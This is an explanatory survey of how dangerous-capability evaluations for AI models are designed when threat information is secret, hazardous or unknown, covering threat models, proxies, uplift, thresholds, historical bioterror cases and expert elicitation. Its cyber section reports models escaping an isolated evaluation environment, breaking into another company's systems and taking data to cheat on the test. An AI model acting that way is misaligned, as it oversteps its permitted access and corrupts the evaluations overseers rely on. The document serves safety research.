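# Designing dangerous-capability evaluations without full threat information

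## What evaluators need to know and what is kept from them

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. Most of these tests concern cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. AI companies run many of them before releasing a new model, and government institutes and outside research groups run others. The results matter because many companies have published safety frameworks that set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, fixed in advance, at which the company promises stronger safeguards or a halt.

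Those promises have already had effects. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey that over 100 experts helped guide, describes how Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in 2025. Testing had not definitively shown that the model had crossed the threshold for CBRN weapons, but Anthropic applied the safeguards because it could not rule this out. OpenAI took similar precautions with ChatGPT Agent, also without definitive evidence.

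Better evidence is hard to get, partly because a good test requires knowing who might attempt an attack, how they would carry it out and where they would probably fail. Much of this is secret, too hazardous to write down, or unknown.

Suppose a company worries that a person with a biology degree and little laboratory experience could use its chatbot to produce a dangerous pathogen. This person is the threat actor. The threat model is the company's description of who this person is, how they would cause harm, what resources they would have, and where the chatbot could help. Suppose specialists expect such people to fail mostly at the laboratory bench, because they cannot work out why an experiment has gone wrong. The company cannot ask volunteers to grow the pathogen, so it asks them to culture a harmless bacterium, and gives half of them the chatbot and the other half only internet search.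 Culturing the bacterium is a proxy, a safer task whose result evaluators take as a sign of a dangerous ability that they do not test directly. Uplift is how much better the volunteers with the chatbot do than those with the stated baseline, here internet search. If the uplift passes a figure that the company set beforehand, the model has reached the threshold.

*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models, defines dangerous capability as the potential for harm, because actual harm also depends on the user's intent, the setting in which the model runs and any filters on its output. Its unusually specific threat model is a person with general scientific literacy who has no specialist training or laboratory but can question a commercial AI service repeatedly.

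### From a test score to a statement about risk

An evaluation score supports a claim about risk only through a series of inferences. Evaluators start from a threat model, identify an obstacle the threat actor faces, choose a task to represent it, obtain a score and compare that score with a threshold. Missing threat information can weaken every step.

Companies are often vague about who the attacker is. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, collected the descriptions of threat actors in the published frameworks of twelve developers as of April 2026. Magic, a developer of coding models, described an attacker with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing. Amazon's framework describes "a non-subject matter expert" for CBRN weapons. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia did not describe an attacker.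 Labels such as "low-skilled" and "well-resourced" recur without definition. This affects testing because, as Zhang points out, the attacker's time and money determine whether a model should count as capable if it succeeds once in a hundred attempts or only if it succeeds once in five. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) adds that evaluators who leave out expert attackers may underestimate the risk. Companies could fix some of this vagueness by writing more carefully, but they are unlikely to learn the real budget and skills of a particular terrorist group without help from a government.

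Evaluators also need to know which missing ability keeps an actor from causing severe harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, calls this a "bottleneck" in its report *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). Domain experts identify bottlenecks partly from historical precedent, and they can be wrong. In the Forum's example, a model might fail a test of whether it can think up new biological threats but still help an attacker with another part of the work that nobody tested.

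Obstacles also differ between actors. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, written by Carter Musheno for the Washington think tank CSIS, pictures each actor on a ladder with some rungs already in place: money, expertise, premises, materials. The same advice from a model may be decisive for a laboratory that lacks only that advice, but nearly useless to a novice who lacks everything else too. Bengio and colleagues report a continuing debate over whether AI mainly makes existing experts more efficient or mainly enables novices. While that debate continues, designers are partly guessing which missing rungs to test.

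The task then has to stand in for the obstacle. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US government's AI testing centre, which later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), sorts test tasks by their relation to the harmful one:

- a close match, such as an authorised attempt to break into a real computer system;
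- a safe proxy, which replaces the dangerous element but requires the same abilities;
- a single step of the harmful task;
- a different task that calls for similar skills;
- a task that is plainly easier than the harmful one.

A model that fails an easier task will presumably fail at the real one. That inference is useful only while models fail, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute notes that leading models already match human experts on many of the easier chemical and biological tasks. A safe proxy is supposed to require the same skills as the dangerous task, but only someone who understands the dangerous procedure can check whether it does. The Institute therefore suggests that scientific and national security experts assess how well the two match.

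A model's score also depends on how hard the evaluators tried. Better prompts, added software tools and further training can raise its performance, and a model that refuses to answer may look less able than it is. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers try to match the effort a realistic adversary would make, so they need some idea of the adversary's skill and resources.

Uplift also depends on the baseline. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds the usual comparison with web search suitable for actors with little technical training, and suggests adding a baseline of specialist textbooks and documents outside the open internet for skilled ones. Many frameworks instead compare a new model with earlier AI models. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* warns that this can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal, because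 each model adds a little risk over the one before and nobody measures the total against a world without AI. Studies also differ in whom they count as a non-expert, which weapons and stages they cover, and how they mark the resulting plans. These differences make their results hard to compare, as Amazon researchers observe in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026).

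A threshold can be hard to interpret even when a company publishes the number. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) reviews the biological tests of eight AI companies and includes an example from Anthropic's account of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic set one threshold for significant additional risk at five times the score of people who had only the internet. Those people scored 25%, which puts the threshold at 125%. This could make sense if the marking scale runs past 100%, but Anthropic did not publish the scale.

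A clear threshold would still leave most of the risk unmeasured. The Frontier Model Forum describes how analysts combine uplift with other quantities, and a rough version of the sum looks like this:

$$\text{added risk} \approx N \times p \times \Delta s \times H$$

Here $N$ is the number of people able to make an attempt, $p$ the chance that any one of them does, $\Delta s$ the increase in their chance of success because of the model, and $H$ the harm if they succeed. A trial with volunteers helps estimate only $\Delta s$, usually through a proxy. The number of likely attackers has to come from elsewhere. If estimates of that number range over a factor of ten, so does the estimate of risk, however large and careful the trial. The Forum says there is no agreed method for this last step, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the link between test results and real-world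 harm among the field's unsolved problems.

Evaluators need to know the threat to interpret either a good or a bad score. Ho and Berg argue that a poor result on biology question sets is a good sign that a model adds little risk, while a strong result is "highly ambiguous". In testimony that Zhang quotes, the machine-learning professor David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons nearly the opposite in February 2026, saying that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe. These views conflict less than they seem to, because a poor score is reassuring about only one route to harm, while Krueger's "safe" covers every route, including those that nobody thought to test. Even for that one route, a poor score is reassuring only if the route requires the tested ability and the evaluators tried hard enough to draw it out. A strong score shows that the model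 has the tested ability, but that makes the model dangerous only if the lack of that ability was what had been stopping people.

### Secret, hazardous or unknown

Evaluators lack threat information for three reasons, and it is worth keeping them apart because they call for different remedies.

Governments keep some of the information secret. Bengio and colleagues note that relevant data is often classified, particularly data on how states use AI. The U.S. AI Safety Institute says that public agencies have sensitive information about threat actors, past incidents and emerging scenarios, and proposes that they give companies suitable threat profiles. To work around this secrecy, the government can either tell cleared staff at the company what to test or help run the test, as US nuclear specialists have done with Anthropic. People without a clearance then have to take the result largely on trust.

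Other facts go uncollected or unpublished because collecting or publishing them could be illegal or dangerous. A researcher who measured how much a chatbot helps volunteers make progress towards a real weapon might break national security law, or inadvertently violate the Biological Weapons Convention or the Chemical Weapons Convention. The findings could also be an information hazard, meaning true information that could help someone do harm if it spread. Bengio and colleagues explain that researchers therefore often use "benign proxy tasks" instead, such as synthesising a pharmaceutical or culturing low-risk bacteria.

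A company may have run a sound test and still have good reason not to describe it. The U.S. AI Safety Institute thinks developers can usefully publish their broad categories of actor and their general method of estimating risk. It advises care with detailed scenarios, risk estimates for particular scenarios and newly identified routes to harm. That seems sensible, though it leaves outsiders unable to check the parts that matter most. Ho and Berg accept that the risk of helping attackers explains some of what companies omit, but doubt that it explains everything. Companies also leave out the range of possible scores and who carried out the expert testing, and neither detail would help an attacker much.

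Some of the information evaluators need does not exist. There have been few chemical and biological attacks, so the historical record is a weak basis for estimating how often attempts occur or succeed. There is no record at all of attacks that depend on new technology. CSIS recounts that in August 2026 researchers used AI models trained on genetic sequences to design viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 of the designs, and 16 worked. The project took expert staff, specially tuned models and extensive laboratory screening. Neither public nor classified records can show what a hostile group might manage with such tools in three years' time, so even designers with security clearances have to rely on forecasts and the judgement of specialists.

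An outsider often cannot tell which of the three reasons applies. A designer who looks for evidence on how often attackers fail at a certain step, and finds none, does not know whether a government is keeping the answer secret or nobody has it.

### How the fields differ

Nuclear weapon design is the most closed of the fields. US law treats design information as secret from the moment it comes into existence, whoever produces it. A company without clearance therefore cannot write a realistic test of weapon design or reliably mark the answers. Physical obstacles to building a weapon partly make up for this gap in testing. CSIS notes that a model can explain uranium enrichment to an ordinary user but cannot supply centrifuges or fissile material. States that already have reactors and engineers are closer to being able to build a weapon, and David Allison and Stephen Herzog, scholars cited by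 CSIS, argue that AI may lower the remaining technical barriers for them.

In biology, much of the science is openly published, but tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down, is scarce. Bengio and colleagues report that models can now supply some of it, for instance by troubleshooting laboratory procedures. Ho and Berg distinguish this from manual skill, which written tests generally miss. Some sceptics regard the need for manual skill as the main reason chatbots will not produce bioweapons. Ho and Berg think this may be overstated, since expert virologists do not seem to rank manual skill well above the other obstacles, but they agree that physical trials are probably necessary to answer the sceptics. Evaluators have paid less attention to chemical weapons than to biological ones.

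Cyber evaluators can test the real threat more directly than evaluators in other fields, because attack techniques circulate publicly and an evaluator can build a target and have a model attack it. But states keep their capabilities secret, so evaluators have no good reference point for the most skilled attackers. Realistic tests can also be dangerous. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated environment, broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and taken information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. According to CSIS, other models have since escaped from controlled cyber tests.

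### The main kinds of test

Evaluators have four main methods. Question sets, or benchmarks, are the cheapest. Software asks the model hundreds or thousands of questions and usually marks the answers. In an agent task, the model uses tools to work through many steps. In a "capture the flag" exercise, for example, it must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In expert red teaming, specialists play the attacker and probe the model as they see fit. Human trials compare people who have the model with people who do not, and so far they have shown clearer gains in written plans than in laboratory work. The Frontier Model Forum judges that automated tests are fast but give a partial picture, while red teaming and human trials take longer and yield evidence closer to real conditions.

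The Forum itself classifies assessments by the argument a developer wants to make, and the same instrument can serve several arguments. A *relative capability assessment* compares a new model with one the developer has already judged safe enough to release. It uses mostly question sets and takes days. It also requires the least new information about threats, because it relies on the earlier judgment, including any mistakes in it.

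When the new model outscores the old one by enough to cause concern, the developer can run a *bottleneck assessment*, which tests for the specific abilities that experts believe attackers lack. This takes from a few days to a couple of weeks and uses question sets, red teaming and sometimes a human trial. Developers often use human expert performance as the benchmark. If a novice with the model still falls well short of a specialist on the key tasks, they conclude that the bottleneck remains, but this conclusion depends on whether the experts chose the right bottleneck to test.

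A *threat simulation assessment* depends less on that choice, because it simulates a long stretch of the scenario. Novices might attempt a core sequence of steps with and without the model, or a model might attack test software from start to finish with no human guidance. The Forum considers this the most direct measure of risk widely available, but acknowledges its defects. Legal and safety limits still require the use of proxies. Organisers may make the task too easy by giving participants a laboratory, materials and a clear goal, all of which a real attacker would have to find alone. A trial with few participants can also miss a real effect. Because these studies are expensive, the Forum suggests running them periodically to gauge the general state of the technology, and applying the results to comparable models.

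## Threat models drawn from past attacks and other public records

Companies without access to classified intelligence can still draw on a large public record of people who tried to build or use mass-casualty weapons. They use this record for threat modelling, which AI developers adapted from cybersecurity and national security, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). Developers start with broad kinds of catastrophe and work down to specific outcomes. Past cases show what real groups attempted and where those groups got stuck.

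### Databases and histories

The University of Maryland's terrorism research centre, START, keeps one of the fullest public lists of events in which non-state actors pursued CBRN weapons. *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2021) introduced the database, which covered 517 events between 1990 and 2017. Of these, 224 were actual uses, and the rest include failed attempts, plots and what START calls "proto-plots". Researchers coded more than 140 variables for each event, such as motive, tactics and consequences. According to START's *Violent Non-State Actor Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear Data Portal*, the centre started afresh because earlier collections were too narrow or too thin, and most gave every source equal weight and made little effort to check that an event had happened. The centre has since added data on the backgrounds of individual users and would-be users (Binder,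 2025, *Global Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear Data Suite*) and a separate database of criminals, who often use the same agents as terrorists.

Analysts can use such a database to count how many plots ended in an attack, or how often groups chose chemicals over pathogens. They need a detailed history to learn why a particular group failed, and few such histories exist. Binder and Ackerman complain that most scholarship on CBRN terrorism is based on theorising without data or on close study of a few prominent cases.

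### What held back two large programmes

Analysts most often cite Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Its earlier biological weapons programme is less well known, but Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, calls it the most extensive non-state programme of its kind yet discovered. Much of the evidence comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), a study that former US Navy Secretary Richard Danzig led for the Washington think tank CNAS. His team interviewed key members of the cult, some of them on death row.

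Aum had about 10,000 members in Japan, spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons and built its own production sites. As far as anyone knows, its biological attacks harmed no one. Bleek's account points to several obstacles. The head of the programme had done doctoral work in virology but lacked practical experience with bacteria. The leader changed direction on a whim, and the cult tended to lose interest when technical problems proved hard. Secrecy also slowed the work and limited the cult's options. Members avoided legitimate suppliers for fear that investigators could trace a purchase, and when police arrested three leaders over a land deal in 1990, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its facilities.

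Bleek thinks Aum most likely never obtained a harmful organism, and that several later obstacles would probably have stopped the cult even if it had. This is a problem for a test designed around a single bottleneck, because a model that could have helped the cult obtain one might not have changed the outcome.

The Soviet Union struggled to transfer production of an anthrax weapon from one site to another, even though it had money, trained scientists and no need to hide from police. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ouagrham-Gormley describes how a Russian institute sent samples and extensive written protocols for the weapon to a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The staff there could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until the designers came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the site took three more years, and the whole effort took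 five.

Ouagrham-Gormley also collected oral histories from former US and Soviet weapons scientists. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ouagrham-Gormley recalls asking some of them whether terrorists could make a bioweapon. They first said it would be easy. When asked to go through the work stage by stage, they kept thinking of further things the terrorists would need to know, and became less sure. An evaluation designer who consults veterans of these programmes should probably ask about the stages before asking for an overall judgement.

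### From a case to a specification

Aum's history suggests a threat model in which a rich group has years to work, its own premises, a scientist trained in a related field and a strong fear of discovery. Such a group has little need of textbook facts. It lacks an experienced colleague and cannot safely approach one, so an AI model would be useful mainly in that role. The evaluator should therefore test whether the model can diagnose problems over a long project.

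Some analysts write these specifications as short stories. *Informing Threat Awareness at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology* (LaLonde, Tobias and colleagues, 2024), a report for the US intelligence community, uses seven vignettes whose actors range from a "dabbler" and a disgruntled graduate student to terrorist groups and nation states.

Zhang replaces the stories with a grid of six attributes, each with four or five tiers. The grid is meant mainly for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. These developers cannot recall a model or monitor its use after release, so they have to think about attackers beforehand.

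| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | Main basis for the tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill with AI | Prompts an existing chatbot | Extends what the field thought possible | A cybersecurity standard for describing attackers |
| Knowledge of the field | None | Intuitive mastery | Research on skill and tacit knowledge |
| Organisation | One person or a cluster of up to four | An institution of 100 or more | 254 cases from a terrorism database |
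| Infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, lasting facilities | A cybersecurity model of intrusions |
| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | 40 plots in Western Europe and some costlier cases |
| Time | Under a day | Over six months | 272 US terrorism cases and records of computer intrusions |

Nearly all the 40 European plots cost less than $50,000. In 2026 dollars, the attacks of September 11 cost roughly $900,000 and Aum's sarin programme about $69 million. Zhang calls the top financial tier preliminary because data on expensive operations is sparse. The figures for time are also rough. Only 272 of 1,360 US cases had usable dates, and the cyber data excludes preparation because it measures only how long intruders were inside a network before anyone noticed.

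The grid is most useful for actors who are strong in one respect and weak in another, because a company that rated two such actors "moderately capable" might give them the same test even if they need different ones. One of Zhang's examples is a radicalised microbiology researcher who works alone for several months with access to a university laboratory and under $1,000. This person already knows the science, so Zhang suggests recruiting participants with doctorates and testing whether the model helps them with planning. Another example is a criminal group of five with good AI skills, moderate funds and little knowledge of its target. Zhang suggests testing how much the model speeds up this group's research on the target over several sessions.

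Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (April 2026 version) starts from the outcome instead. CB1 is the spread of known medium-impact chemical or biological weapons to actors of low or moderate skill, working in small cells. CB2 is the spread of high-impact weapons, equivalent to known agents, to high-skilled actors in well-resourced groups. CB3 covers novel biological weapons. For CB1, Meta looks for a model that has specialist knowledge and can explain it to a non-expert. For CB2 the users are already experts, so Meta looks for doctoral-level knowledge of particular threats and, in one scenario, the ability to work with biological design software. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) reports that most developers have settled on a threshold of help that meaningfully reduces the expertise, resources or time a low-skill actor needs, and CB1 is close to that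 threshold.

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) shows the definitions in use. Meta tested an open-weight coding model on one collection of question sets on knowledge and experimental design, and used the results to assess both outcomes. The model scored at or below comparable open models, so Meta concluded that releasing it was unlikely to add to the risk of either. Like other relative assessments, this comparison needed little information about attackers. But Meta optimistically assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, and so did not test what the model could do after hostile retraining. That assumption is plausible for a small cell of novices, but a well-resourced group of skilled scientists could presumably find someone to do the retraining. Meta says it intends to explore such tests in future.

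### The dispute over tacit knowledge

The Aum Shinrikyo and Stepnogorsk cases both suggest that the need for tacit knowledge is a serious barrier. Researchers disagree about whether it still is, now that a novice can ask an AI model for help.

Ouagrham-Gormley thinks AI changes little for novices. Written protocols omit part of what their authors know, and every laboratory has to adapt them to its own water, equipment and staff. Novices cannot tell when a chatbot's advice is wrong, and even correct advice, like a written protocol, does not give them laboratory skills. Scientists pass on some of their skill only by working side by side, often without noticing. A team also has knowledge that no single member holds and that tends to disappear when the team splits up. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists likewise cites state programmes and terrorist plots as evidence that information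 alone is not enough. LaLonde and colleagues judged in early 2024 that AI was "highly unlikely to provide dramatic capabilities to an unskilled actor". They advised repeating the analysis at least once a year, and models have improved a great deal since.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments give too much weight to tacit knowledge. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive, and past efforts to document how to produce viruses. From these cases they list what a technical project needs to succeed, all of which a language model can describe in words. They questioned three models from 2024 about a virological test case, judged the guidance accurate, and concluded that such models can already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.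 Harvard's Belfer Center also expects models to troubleshoot for users and to substitute for knowledge that once took decades to acquire. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices can now use models to design experiments and troubleshoot protocols in tasks done entirely on a computer.

The Norwegian case is weaker evidence than it looks, because it involved chemistry. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that Danzig, when presenting the Aum study, said a trained person can follow a recipe for a chemical weapon but needs "a hands-on feel" to grow bacteria. Aum's record fits this, since its sarin killed people and its biological agents did not. Brent and McKelvey's conversations with the models show that the models gave good advice, but nobody had to carry it out.

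The Soviet case is also inconclusive. The staff at Stepnogorsk failed with documents and made progress once visiting scientists could answer their questions. Like the documents, a chatbot offers only words, but like the scientists, it responds to the user's particular problem. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* suggests that a list of instructions from a chatbot is unlikely to be enough, but that more interactive teaching might be. Even after the scientists arrived, the plant needed three more years of experiments, and a chatbot seems unlikely to have spared it most of that work.

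The two sides also mean different things by "tacit knowledge." OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, written with the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific. Some questions have answers known only to people who have tried the procedure themselves. Every model tested scored above 63%, the score of a PhD expert at the 80th percentile, but none beat the 80% that experts reached by consensus. Ouagrham-Gormley objects to treating tacit knowledge as a stock of laboratory tips that people can put into words, and multiple-choice questions can test only such tips. The scores are good evidence that models can now supply these tips, but laboratory trials are needed to find out whether a novice can then do the work.

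Ouagrham-Gormley also criticizes most assessments for stopping at the early stage, where someone designs or obtains an agent, although production, storage and delivery each require different skills. LaLonde and colleagues explicitly left out delivery. A good score on early-stage tests therefore makes an actor seem closer to a working weapon than they are.

### How far past cases can be trusted

According to Bleek, Aum and whoever mailed the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States are the only non-state actors known to have tried to make and spread an airborne biological weapon. The letters killed five people, and Aum's attempts killed nobody. One success among two actors is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 1% and 99%. START's 517 events are a larger sample only because they include different kinds of weapons and count plots as well as attacks.

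The sample is also skewed towards plots that police uncovered and failures that came to light later. Chance played a large part even in the discovery of Aum's biological programme. Neighbours complained of a foul smell after one release in 1993 and police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack two years later. Without that attack, the programme might have stayed unknown. Japanese investigators then concentrated on the chemical programme, because it had caused the casualties. Missing cases could make the task look harder than it is, if competent groups hid successfully, or make attempts look rarer than they are, if many amateurs failed unnoticed.

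State programmes are even harder to study from public records. The United States ended its offensive biological programme in 1969 and the Soviet one ended in the early 1990s, so the best public histories describe old equipment and methods.

Because there are so few cases, analysts can use the same one to support opposite conclusions. *CBRN Annotated Bib*, a US National Defense University bibliography, notes that writers on both sides of the debate about CBRN terrorism cite Aum. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) recalls that several senior American figures predicted a mass-casualty attack with such weapons within five or ten years. The attack did not come, and sceptics can fairly point to that. But Bleek attributes Aum's failure as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the task, and a better-run group might get further.

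None of these actors had AI, so their record is only a baseline. Meta needs such a baseline because its framework counts an outcome as catastrophic only if the actor could not already achieve it, at that scale or cost, without general-purpose AI. Past cases are the best public evidence of what each kind of actor could already do, but they cannot show how much further the same people would get with a model, or how many others would try once they had one. Meta uses workshops with specialists to fill these gaps, but concedes that "unknown unknowns" will remain and that work on certain catastrophic risks has to include government officials.

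## Estimates from experts

When past cases don't provide enough data, evaluators ask specialists for estimates through a structured procedure called expert elicitation. Its best-known form is the Delphi study, which the RAND think tank developed in the 1950s. Experts answer separately and give their reasons, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their answers. Nuclear regulators have long relied on expert judgements. For a 1990 assessment of five American nuclear power plants, several hundred experts estimated hundreds of quantities over several years. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) estimate in *Scalable Delphi* that an ordinary three-round Delphi study takes three to four months.

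### One question, asked twice

Several recent studies of AI risk use a method called IDEA, named after its four steps: investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. Suppose the question is how likely a criminal group is to build working malware with help from a certain AI model. Each expert first reads the background material and then, working alone, gives four numbers: a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two. An expert might say 40%, with a range from 25% to 60%, and be 80% confident in the range. Experts choose their own range and then rate their confidence in it because this seems to reduce overconfidence.

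The experts then discuss their answers to clarify what the question means, bring out evidence and expose weak reasoning. They do not have to agree. Afterwards each expert gives a second estimate, and the organisers combine these mathematically, for instance by averaging. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) also includes some practice with probabilities for the experts, and uses superforecasters, generalists with a strong record in forecasting, to question the experts' reasons.

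### From a benchmark score to a probability

An early trial of the method came from SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried to connect one step of a cyberattack to Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag exercises. In their scenario, a criminal group tricks its way into a large company's systems and then has to create and deploy malware. Professional forecasters had estimated a 25% chance of success at that step without AI.

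The organisers chose five exercises, which had taken the fastest human teams from 7 minutes for the easiest to 5.5 hours for the hardest. For each exercise, the experts assumed it was the hardest one the AI model could solve and estimated how likely the group was to succeed with that model's help.

Seven of the twenty invited experts answered every question in the two-hour workshop, and the organisers later excluded two participants who had misread the question. The experts thought the models of early 2025 raised the chance of success from 25% to 30–35%. They thought a model that could solve every Cybench task would raise it to 40–65%.

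That last range is wide mainly because the experts discussed the question in two separate groups, which reached different views. Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skill, so a model that solves hard exercises would help them a great deal. Group B thought that the exercises were isolated puzzles, unlike real malware work, which is messy, and that few criminals know how to get much out of a model.

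The published answers for the fourth exercise show that discussion brought the estimates within each group closer together but widened the gap between the groups. Three experts in Group A started at 40%, 55% and 60%, and finished at 55%, 60% and 60%. Two in Group B started at 32% and 35%, and both finished at 33%. If the organisers had run only one group, they would have seen fairly close agreement and no sign that another group would answer differently.

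The experts disagreed partly because of how the questions were worded. They wanted to know whether the model could solve the exercise once or every time, how good the company's defences were, and how long the criminals had. Some also felt inclined to raise their estimates at each step because each exercise was harder than the last.

Murray and colleagues conclude that building more such exercises will not help. The experts already knew what the imagined model could do but disagreed about what that meant for a real attack. Human trials would leave less to interpretation.

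### Fifty estimates from each expert

In December 2025 the same organisation extended the approach from one step to whole attacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, cover nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state. Each scenario has the same basic structure:

$$\text{expected annual harm} = N \times a \times P \times D$$

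$N$ is the number of attackers, $a$ the number of attempts each makes in a year, $P$ the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $D$ the damage in dollars from a success. A model could affect any of these. It might draw in new attackers or speed up existing ones without making any single attempt more likely to succeed.

The researchers treat an attack as a chain in which every step has to succeed. They therefore obtain $P$ by multiplying the chances of the separate steps, each on the assumption that the previous one has worked:

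$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_k$$

Murray and colleagues first fill in all these values for a world without useful AI, using incident reports, industry statistics and case studies, and then have a specialist review them. A reviewer given a finished set of numbers may approve them without much scrutiny. To test for this, the team secretly falsified three of twelve probabilities before sending them to one reviewer, who objected to all three. The result is reassuring, though it comes from a single reviewer.

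A panel then estimates how each value would change with AI. As in the pilot, benchmark tasks of rising difficulty stand for rising levels of ability. The worked example is a ransomware attack on a small business. It has ten risk factors and five tasks, so each expert has to supply

$$10 \times 5 = 50 \text{ estimates.}$$

Each estimate consists of the four IDEA numbers and a written reason, so each of the two rounds requires 200 numbers. To reduce the work, the researchers left out steps that already had at least an 85% chance of success without AI, but one scenario could still take up to a month of part-time work. Nine of the 43 experts they approached agreed to take part. These nine covered only the small-business scenario, and language models simulating experts supplied the estimates for the other eight scenarios.

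The nine experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. They also disagreed more about quantities as the tasks got harder. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed 1, whereas the number of attackers has no such limit.

To combine the answers, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. The final distribution therefore preserves the experts' disagreement. In the small-business example, the mean lies above the middle half of the results, so a minority of very high estimates largely determines it.

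Small panels are also vulnerable to individual mistakes. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently having ignored it, and another gave the same answer for all five tasks. The experts also differed in how they set their ranges. Murray and colleagues measured how closely each expert gave wider ranges, as one might expect, when their best guess was further from everyone else's. The correlations ran from 0.08, which is almost none, to 0.8.

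### Forecasts of an epidemic

The largest study of this kind in biology, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for conditional forecasts, which are estimates of how likely one event is if another happens. Participants first estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, then estimated it again under thirteen assumptions about what AI models could do by early 2026.

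The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if a model could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The experts put it at 1.25% if AI let half of all non-experts make influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

Most participants did not expect a model to match the virologists until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, then tried the test with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched them by April 2025. Taken literally, the panel's answers would now put the risk at 1.5%, but a participant who had expected this to take five more years might reasonably lower that figure on learning of o3's result. They may have imagined that a model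 able to match the virologists would also be far more capable in other ways.

A later survey, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compared the result of a laboratory trial with predictions collected from 77 people before the result came out. In the trial, the nonprofit Active Site had novices attempt three tasks related to making a virus, some with AI models and some with only the internet.

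| Share of novices completing all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work but made the least accurate estimates, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. But there were only 17 of them, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Experts had expected too little of AI on the written test, while here they expected too much of it in the lab. An evaluator therefore cannot correct expert estimates by assuming that experts always overestimate AI or always underestimate it.

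When Parry and colleagues told the forecasters the result, 65 of them answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would put the risk at 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found 25% success with AI and 5% without. A fivefold effect in the laboratory would roughly double their initial estimate of the risk outside it, where an attacker faces many obstacles that the trial left out.

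### From a trial result to expected deaths

Instead of asking for the final probability directly, Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, builds it up from parts. The report, from the research organisation GovAI, deals with a single threat model, in which one person or a group of up to five engineers a virus to start an epidemic. It multiplies six quantities:

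$$\text{expected deaths per year} = A \times L \times O \times R \times E \times D$$

$A$ is the number of people with the relevant education and enough money. $L$ is the share who could make the virus in a laboratory, and $O$ is the share of those who could also overcome the practical obstacles outside a laboratory. $R$ is the share who would try in a given year, $E$ is the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and $D$ is the number of deaths if it does.

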